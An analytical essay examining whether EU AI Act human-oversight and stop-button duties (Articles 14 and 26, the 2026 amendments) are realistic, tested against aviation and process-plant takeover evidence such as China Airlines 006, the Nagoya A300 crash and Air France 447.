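# Legal human-oversight and stop-button requirements tested against takeover evidence

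## The takeover problem and three questions for the law

Human oversight is the legal duty to let people monitor an automated or AI system while it is in use and override or stop it. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems, those subject to the Act's strict requirements. Rules for machinery, nuclear plants, aircraft and automated cars are based on a similar idea, often in the narrower form of a stop function, meaning a button, switch or procedure that ends or suspends operation. These rules all depend on people being able to do something useful once they step in. Engineers and psychologists have studied that assumption for decades in research on takeover, in which a person assumes control of a process that automation was running, either by choice or because the automation stopped.

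On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. For nearly three minutes the autopilot kept the wings close to level by turning the control wheel steadily further left, until it reached the limit of what it could command. The aircraft then began to roll right. The captain, intent on the falling airspeed, disconnected the autopilot when the roll had reached 64 degrees. The aircraft rolled onto its back and lost 10,310 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had dropped out of cloud and he could see the horizon, and landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986),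 which gives the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to watch his flight instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Until he disconnected the autopilot, the captain was exercising supervisory control, in which a person sets the targets and watches while computers do the continuous steering. He could not switch off and wait, because an aircraft in flight cannot immediately reach a safe state, a condition in which a system can stay without causing harm and without further action. Supervisors can also be affected by deskilling and startle. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because automation has removed the practice that kept it up. Startle is the involuntary reaction to a sudden, unexpected event, and it can crowd out deliberate thought for some seconds. The NTSB found that the pilots of Flight 006 had become spatially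 disoriented and so mistook their working attitude indicators for broken ones, and that the flight engineer wrongly concluded that the three remaining engines had also failed. It did not use the word "startle".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. The NTSB described two DC-10 landings, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, in which the crews left an automatic throttle on although it was holding speeds well above those they had calculated. Both aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

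### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why takeovers go badly. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which comes down to watching the automation and stepping in when it fails.

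Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault, and both fade. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly from one level to another in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Because fine control of timing and force decays without use, a veteran who has spent years watching may now perform like the novice. The veteran will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. People easily recall only the knowledge they use often, and they retain classroom teaching poorly without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

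Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who was not already in control and must suddenly act has not had that time and decides on minimum information.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than intervening in it. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the designers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a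 person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and less workload than usual, but they tend to have less skill and more workload. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. The 747's autopilot did this with the dead engine two years after the paper appeared. Bainbridge's last irony is that the best automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

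The paper is a short review and reports no new experiment, and some of the studies it cites point the other way. In one, control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot than without. In another, pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed their attention. Bainbridge also thought the decay could be slowed if operators took hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practised regularly on a simulator. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her argument therefore leaves room for takeovers that work, provided operators get enough practice. Interest in it has lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case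 studies in three technology-dependent domains to find where the ironies persist.

### Competence, time and the state left behind

Any takeover, and any law that relies on one, raises three questions. Was the person competent to take over? Did they have enough time? What state did the system leave things in?

Competence here means the ability to do what this takeover demands, and a licence is weak evidence of it. The captain of Flight 006 had flown 15,494 hours and had handled an engine failure on 11 of his initial simulator flights. But his airline did not train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes, and the NTSB found that the major American carriers did not either. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA (the US aviation regulator), describes a 2005 test of 16 airline pilots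 on emergency steps they should have known by heart. The pilots sat in front of a poster of the flight deck, under little stress, and did not know the test was about memory. They still had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the right procedure. According to the same experiment, airline pilots study these steps only before a proficiency check, usually every six or twelve months.

The question of time has a simple form. Time available is the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the point after which harm cannot be prevented. Time required is what a person needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act. A takeover can succeed only if

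$$T_{\text{available}} > T_{\text{required}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

and the difference between the two sides is the time margin. Take an invented case in which harm becomes unavoidable eight seconds after an alarm. The operator needs two seconds to notice the alarm, five to work out what is wrong, two to decide and one to press the stop button. The margin is minus two seconds. If engineers replace the button with one that takes no time at all to press, the margin is still minus one. The stop function works perfectly in both versions, and an inspector who tested only the button would find nothing wrong.

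Automation can reduce the margin in two ways. It can mask a fault, which delays the first usable sign, and it can keep the operator at a distance from the process, which lengthens diagnosis. A better display or an earlier alarm may therefore help more than a faster switch. There is also a trade-off between competence and time. Chandra and colleagues cite a simulator comparison in which crews made fewer errors with a quick-reference checklist than from memory, but took longer.

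The margin also shrinks while people wait. On Flight 006, the engine stopped responding 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB judged that the crew had had more than enough time to prevent the upset, but almost none was left by the end.

Bainbridge drew a rule from this for designers. If a process can safely be left alone for several minutes, a person can shut it down. If failures are somewhat faster, heavily practised manual responses may gain some time. If failures happen within a few seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactor faults, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response, and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process.

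The last question is what situation the person takes over, and which effects of the automation remain after they act. At Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the copilot of another China Airlines flight, an Airbus A300, accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which adds thrust to climb away from a landing. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he pushed the control yoke forward to get back down to the approach path. The autopilot, engaged in the same mode, compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, towards its nose-up limit. The University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* adds that he did not disconnect the autopilot until 40 seconds after the captain had noticed the mode, although the captain had repeatedly told him to. The autopilot did disconnect, but the captain then took over an aircraft that was close to the ground with its tail still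 set to pitch it upwards, and it crashed.

### Three things "intervene" can mean

A law requiring that a person be able to intervene may refer to quite different acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework, counts correcting an output, halting a process and even retraining a system as interventions. It also treats human takeover from a failing system as one way oversight can reduce harm. Three acts matter most at the moment of use.

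| Intervention | Skill it needs | State it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an output | Judging the case well enough to see the error | The person's own decision, or none; the system runs on and may repeat the error |
| Taking manual control | Running the process by hand from whatever condition the automation left it in | A live process that now depends on the person |
| Halting the system | Recognising that it must stop, and knowing what the stop sets off | A stopped process, harmless only if standing still is a safe state |

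Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who rejects one of its findings must still diagnose the patient. If the hospital switches the tool off, the staff must read every incoming scan unaided, which amounts to taking manual control. Their ability to do this at that volume depends on how much unaided reading they have done lately. A provider (in the AI Act, the party that develops a system and places it on the market) could build a flawless off switch without helping staff read scans unaided.

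Rejecting an output also comes in two forms, and the time condition affects them differently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the human as a "gate", without whom no output takes effect, from the human as a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. An output waits until the gatekeeper acts, so slowness only causes delay, whereas the person at the switch must act within the veto window or the output goes through. That window can be too short to use, as with a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, although people can set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux add that a person in the right position can oversee the process effectively only if they also have the capacity, information and authority to do so.

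### Limits of the evidence

Most detailed accounts of takeovers come from accident investigations, which begin when something has gone wrong. In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that this has skewed the picture of what people contribute. Analysts link up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents to human error, while hardly anyone records the routine corrections that keep flights uneventful. Holbrook and colleagues cite a joint government and industry working group's figure that 20 per cent of flights have malfunctions that require the crew to intervene, and say that most recoveries are seamless.

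Flight 006 is an example. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two earlier flights that month. Both times the crew restarted it at around 30,000 feet or below and continued to their destination. Those successes are on the public record only because the crew of Flight 006 lost control and the NTSB examined the aircraft's logbook.

It is harder to say how far the successes outnumber the failures. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, estimates more than 157,000 interventions for every accident to which human error contributed. The calculation starts with 629,000 successful jet flights per accident between 2007 and 2016 and assumes that pilots managed a malfunction on a fifth of them, about 126,000. It then divides by 0.8, the share of accidents that involve human error. But the result counts interventions, and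 many of those malfunctions would have hurt nobody if the crew had done nothing. Chandra and colleagues also report the 20 per cent more cautiously than either the union or NASA: the working group had identified malfunctions as a "threat" to managing the flight path on that share of normal flights. Malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the 26 accidents that the group studied, or about four. Managing a faulty pump or sensor is also often not a takeover from automation. The safest reading is that successful interventions are common and that nobody has a good count of them.

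Accident numbers are also a poor way to judge whether an oversight rule works. Holbrook and colleagues note that in a system as safe as commercial aviation, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics, and by then thousands of other things have changed.

A 1985 autopilot is also very different from a modern AI system. Gaube and colleagues list the differences that trouble overseers: AI systems act with more independence, their workings are opaque and probabilistic, and their performance can drift after deployment. The findings about people (skills fade without practice, attention lapses, newcomers need time to understand a situation) probably carry over, since the overseers are still people. Findings about the machines carry over less well. The captain of Flight 006 could have known in advance that his autopilot would never move the rudder, but no one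 can write a comparably dependable list of what a large neural network will never do. However, many AI systems produce scores, drafts or diagnoses that a reviewer can consider for hours, so the time condition may be easy to meet and competence may be the harder question.

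## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of the AI systems on the EU market fall into the AI Act's high-risk class. These systems must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Apart from one rule on biometric identification, it does not require a person to watch every high-risk system or approve each of its decisions. Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer (the party that uses the system under its authority) to find suitable people and assign the oversight to them.

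### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", the only word in the paragraph that requires more than the existence of controls.

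Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines this misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. If the vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on are right, it is foreseeable that an operator will stop watching a reliable system. A lawyer could therefore argue that the provider must design for inattentive overseers as well as attentive ones. No court has had to decide this.

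Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider might build an alarm into a control system and specify that the deployer should have two people on each shift.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do.

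Point (a) covers understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitoring it to detect and address anomalies. On Flight 006, a display showing how close the autopilot was to the limit of its control over the wings would have been one such measure.

Point (b) is to stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives people information or recommendations to act on. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the legislative history that explains why the Act names only this one.

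Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.

Point (d) covers overseers' ability to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is possible only where the effects can be undone, as when an official reopens a refused benefit claim. An operator cannot take back chlorine that a controller has already added to drinking water.

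Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that one of them, even the stop function, does not suit its product. Sometimes the provider will be right, since a single button that switched off an airliner's flight controls would be dangerous. But the provider makes this judgement itself, and for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, Article 43 lets it assess its own compliance without an outside body.

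Paragraph 5 makes an exception for biometric systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is a "gate" in Baum and Laux's sense, and the only place where Article 14 says how many people must do the checking. But EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

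### Who has to be competent

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves. Negotiators added the binding duty on deployers later.

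Recital 73 of the final Act states that the provider's measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the competence, training and authority for the role. The system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to the human operator. The system should also include mechanisms to guide overseers on whether, when and how to intervene. The word "when" is the recital's closest reference to timing.

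This division of labour comes from EU product safety law, which concentrates on manufacturers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is a poor match for the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, the working environment and whether overseers answer for their decisions. All of these can affect how far people over-rely on a machine, yet only the provider has a duty that mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read point (b) as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely, but they see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could meet.

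The measures would have to differ with the kind of oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier take ideas such as prompts in the work interface and slower decision-making from American efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts. Slowing down may help a caseworker who reviews an AI recommendation, but it could be dangerous for an operator with ten seconds to stop a machine. Point (b) covers both situations.

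Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a test of the overseer's skill. "Necessary" competence could mean a certificate, a day's course or monthly practice on a simulator. A certificate does not prepare its holder for every takeover, as the captain of Flight 006 found. The deployer's duty also does not specify how recent the training must be.

Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that having a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases. Parliament added that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". This second point is close to Bainbridge's account of deskilling, but the Act's final recitals do not repeat it.

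### Response time and the safe state

Article 14 sets no response time. Point (a) of the 2021 proposal required that overseers be able to detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible", but the final text omits those words.

The Act does not expressly require anyone to work out the time margin for each system, though a general law could hardly prescribe a single number of seconds for everything from recruitment software to power grids. The calculation needs information from both the provider, which knows how fast the system acts and how early it can signal a fault, and the deployer, which knows how many screens the operator is watching and when that operator last handled a similar fault. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer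 free to organise its own staff and resources while doing so. Both parties could comply with these provisions without finding out that the operator's time margin is negative.

The best legal argument against that outcome relies on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. A person who cannot act before the harm occurs is not overseeing the system effectively, however good the stop button is. The argument is strong, but it leaves the calculation to a court or a market surveillance authority, possibly after an accident.

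The Act does not define "safe state". Neither that term nor "human oversight" is among the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the 2024 text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended law, shows new definitions for small and mid-sized companies but none for these terms. The closest guidance is in the robustness rules, where Article 15(4) mentions backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes these as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits.

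It is also unclear what must come to a safe halt. Point (e) refers to "the system", and Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. If an operator stops an AI system that sets pump speeds in a waterworks, the software may halt cleanly while the pumps carry on at the last speed it chose. The provider has complied on a narrow reading, but a broader reading would require the pumps to come to a safe halt too. The broader reading better fits the aim of oversight stated in paragraph 2, which is to reduce risks to health and safety. It also fits the Nagoya accident, where disconnecting the autopilot did not undo what it had done to the stabiliser.

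### How the stop clause changed

The 2021 proposal already required that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The clause set no further condition, so a system could have complied by halting in any state.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that added a requirement for the system to come to a halt in a safe state. It also added an exception, under which humans would not need to be able to intervene or stop the system if their interference increased the risks or would harm performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final text of 2024 kept the safe-state requirement and dropped the exception. The last negotiations were held in private, and the recitals give no reason for the deletion.

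The part of the exception about increased risk was sensible, because people sometimes make things worse by stepping in, and stopping some processes is more dangerous than letting them run. The part about performance was much broader. A provider with good statistics could have claimed that its system was better than any human overseer, so every override would harm performance, and left out the controls altogether. The systems with the best average record would then have had the weakest oversight, even though a system that is better than people on average can still make errors that a person would catch.

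Some of the exception probably survives in the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which a provider can use to justify leaving out a stop function where stopping is hazardous. The provider can also rely on point (e), which joins intervening and interrupting with "or". Unlike the Parliament's text, the final qualifier does not specify the circumstances that would excuse a provider. A clearer rule would have required a provider who omits the stop function to show why stopping is dangerous and what the overseer can do instead.

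### The 2026 amendments

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and a year later for the products covered by Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. It kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changed which systems they cover and how they come to apply.

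| Type of system | How the Article 14 requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Directly, along with the deployer's duties in Article 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Directly, except where the Commission limits them because product law gives equivalent protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Section B of Annex I | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
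| Aircraft and road vehicles, also in Section B | Through aviation and vehicle rules that must take the requirements into account | As regulators write or revise those rules |

The move of machinery from Section A to Section B matters for takeover because much of the equipment that people have to stop quickly is machinery. Article 14 does not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which has its own stop rules, and these additions must ensure that the AI Act's high-risk requirements "are reflected". This is a firmer instruction than the one for aviation, where rule-makers need only take the requirements into account.

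The machinery rules must reflect all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and four further articles. Article 26, which contains the duty to assign competent, trained and properly supported people to oversight, is not among them and does not apply directly to Section B products. The Act's design requirements for oversight will therefore carry over to AI in machinery, but the duty to assign suitable people will not. The gap is smaller in practice because EU law on work equipment requires employers to train workers who use machines, but that duty is general and was not written for people who supervise a machine and step in only when it fails.

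The Regulation also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the recitals, the stricter duty did not suit all organisations and burdened smaller companies. The change should make little difference for high-risk systems, since Article 26(2) still requires the necessary competence. Article 4 is the Act's only competence rule for all other systems.

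A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

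### The missing standard

A provider who wants to know what interface, warnings or training are enough will look to a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft for human oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency.

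The European Union cited delays in preparing standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The Regulation also extended the guidelines that the Commission must issue on the high-risk requirements to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, but set no deadline for that part.

The standard is the natural place to add what the Act leaves out. It could require providers to state how much time operators would have in foreseeable failures, measure how long representative operators need, and specify what state a stop leaves the equipment in. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related proposal that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and human-AI interaction, and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Referring to current research would let the requirements keep up with the evidence, but it would also give companies room to argue about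 what the evidence shows. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the research on what causes automation bias in high-risk uses as complex and uncertain.

### Is a plant optimiser a safety component?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Suppose a water company buys a learned controller that adjusts pumps and valves to use less electricity, and the provider markets it as an energy-saving product. Operators watch it from a control room and take over when it fails, much like the operators in Bainbridge's process plants.

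The controller could be high-risk in two ways. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products listed in Annex I, such as pressure equipment, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. In either case the controller has to be a safety component, which Article 3(14) defines as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

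The July 2026 Regulation narrowed the part about safety functions, so a component now has such a function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According to a recital, this excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Under a new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of these activities are not safety components. These provisions alone would put the water controller outside the high-risk class because of how the provider describes it.

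Under Article 6(1b), an AI system is a safety component despite the exclusion if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The controller's classification therefore depends on both its description and what happens in the plant when it fails or malfunctions.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate what counts as a safety component with an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system's purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. An AI system that just schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component, because a failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* adds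 the example of a lift system that controls door timing, which may be intended for efficient operation but could injure someone if it malfunctioned.

The water controller looks like the gas appliance under the product examples, but the infrastructure examples suggest the opposite. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI pressure sensor for drinking-water networks as high-risk but excludes an AI system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because "core safety functions are handled separately". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft excludes optimisation systems that do not themselves perform a direct protective function. It also reports that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same controller could be high-risk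 at one waterworks and not at another.

Some of the infrastructure examples are hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), or with each other. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in an AI system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the system from the high-risk class because it sees no direct link to harm. In another example, a system that detects anomalies in grid data, and so supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, is high-risk. A very similar anomaly detector, whose results a human operator checks, is not high-risk because it only enriches the operator's decision-making.

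That last distinction is hard to reconcile with the evidence on automation bias. An operator who trusts a detector may do nothing when it stays silent, so a missed anomaly can cause harm even though the detector controls nothing. Article 14(4)(b) addresses this risk by singling out systems that give people information or recommendations. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, according to the draft's general part, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The grid examples come close to letting it do so.

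The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are still in draft. They give the end of the consultation as 23 July 2026, the day before the Official Journal published the new Regulation, and they quote the old definition of a safety component. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The European Commission (2026) notes in the draft that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

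The most defensible answer for the water company depends on what else protects the plant. If relief valves and hard-wired trips keep pressure and chemical doses within safe limits whatever the controller does, a faulty controller wastes electricity and is probably not a safety component. If the controller can push the plant past a safe limit with no independent safeguard to stop it, Article 6(1b) should apply, and the text of a regulation outranks an example in draft guidance. This distinction is reasonable because it rewards designs whose safety does not depend on a quick human takeover.

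Classification is harder when the controller stops working. The draft guidelines count loss of availability as a kind of failure, at least for products. Losing the controller is an inconvenience if the operators still know how to run the waterworks by hand, but it could become a hazard if they have not done so for five years. Whether the failure "would endanger" anyone would then depend partly on the operators' skill, but the duties that protect that skill apply only once the system counts as high-risk. If the controller falls outside that class, the AI Act gives the operators no right to a stop function or to training for manual control, and only the weakened literacy duty remains. Other laws on water safety and workplace safety still apply, but the Act itself does not require anyone to check whether the operators can still run the plant by hand.

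### Can people do what the law expects?

An influential criticism of oversight rules predates the final Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by public bodies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms by offering reassurance without fixing their flaws. For example, a government can answer objections to a faulty risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

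Green proposed moving the burden to institutions, rather than having governments leave the algorithms to run alone. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The evidence for Green's first conclusion comes mainly from people reviewing predictions and recommendations, and it applies unevenly to takeovers. Airline crews routinely deal with malfunctions, so people can oversee at least some automation. Those crews have years of training, regular checks and purpose-built instruments, whereas many officials who review algorithmic scores have none of these. His demand for evidence suits takeovers especially well because their results are easier to observe. An instructor can put an operator in a simulator, cause a fault and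 time the response. A contested decision on a benefit or a prison sentence may have no agreed correct answer to compare with the reviewer's. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a serious obstacle to enforcing the awareness duty, since automation bias is hard to prove without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, raised a different problem in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can end up protecting the technology in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over while the system and its makers keep their reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447.

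Article 14 could encourage people to blame the human overseer for an accident. A provider could show that it had warned the overseer about automation bias, explained the system's limitations and fitted a stop button. The overseer would then appear to have had everything necessary and failed to act, even if there had been no time to use any of it. The Act offers partial protection because its fines fall on "operators", which Article 3 defines as providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. An employee in a control room is not an operator in this sense, but a self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system could be. Nothing in the Act prevents an employer from dismissing the overseer or a prosecutor from charging them under national law.

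Elish chose her accident cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often blame is misplaced. Operators also make real mistakes, as the captain of Flight 006 did. A fair investigation would have to establish whether the time margin was positive before judging the operator. This is another reason for providers and deployers to calculate the margin in advance.

Defenders of oversight mostly accept the evidence but draw a different conclusion from it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the duty strengthened and spread more evenly between provider and deployer. They also warn that an overseer who constantly hears that the machine may be wrong can start to reject good outputs, which harms the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight of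 automated decision-making that described many common assumptions about human overseers as too optimistic and proposed practical measures for providers and deployers. The framework by Gaube and colleagues widens the task to include retraining, which can happen days or months after an error, when nobody has to react in seconds. This is a good answer to Green for a system whose mistakes build up gradually, but it doesn't help an operator whose plant is already in trouble.

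Another defence is that oversight serves purposes besides catching errors. Recital 27 of the Act links human oversight to human dignity and personal autonomy. A person refused asylum may have a legitimate interest in having another human being consider the case, answer for the decision and be open to persuasion, even if a machine would be right slightly more often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's concern with automation bias may reflect a choice by society to accept some human error so that people keep making the decisions.

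That argument is strongest where the system makes decisions about people and there is time to reconsider them. It is much weaker in a waterworks or a cockpit, where the people at risk mainly need the takeover to succeed. An operator who has the authority to intervene but not the skill or the time may satisfy a demand for accountability, but Elish objects that holding that operator accountable is unfair.

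## Air France 447: flying by hand after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected in cruise, leaving two qualified pilots to fly by hand. They had full authority over the aircraft, the engines worked and the controls responded. French accident investigators recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later and found that the takeover had gone wrong within a minute.

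### Four minutes and twenty-three seconds

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, through the band of storms near the equator. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and a more experienced copilot on the left was monitoring.

Ice crystals had begun to block the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the computed speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift.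 At cruising height the margin before a stall is small.

A gust rolled the aircraft about 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying said he had the controls, moved his sidestick from side to side almost to its limits, and pulled the nose up. Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. The monitoring pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings, then noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

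Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected maximum thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, lost speed and began to fall with its nose still pointing up. Over the next minute the adjustable stabiliser at the tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there until the end of the flight. By then the original fault had gone. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds.

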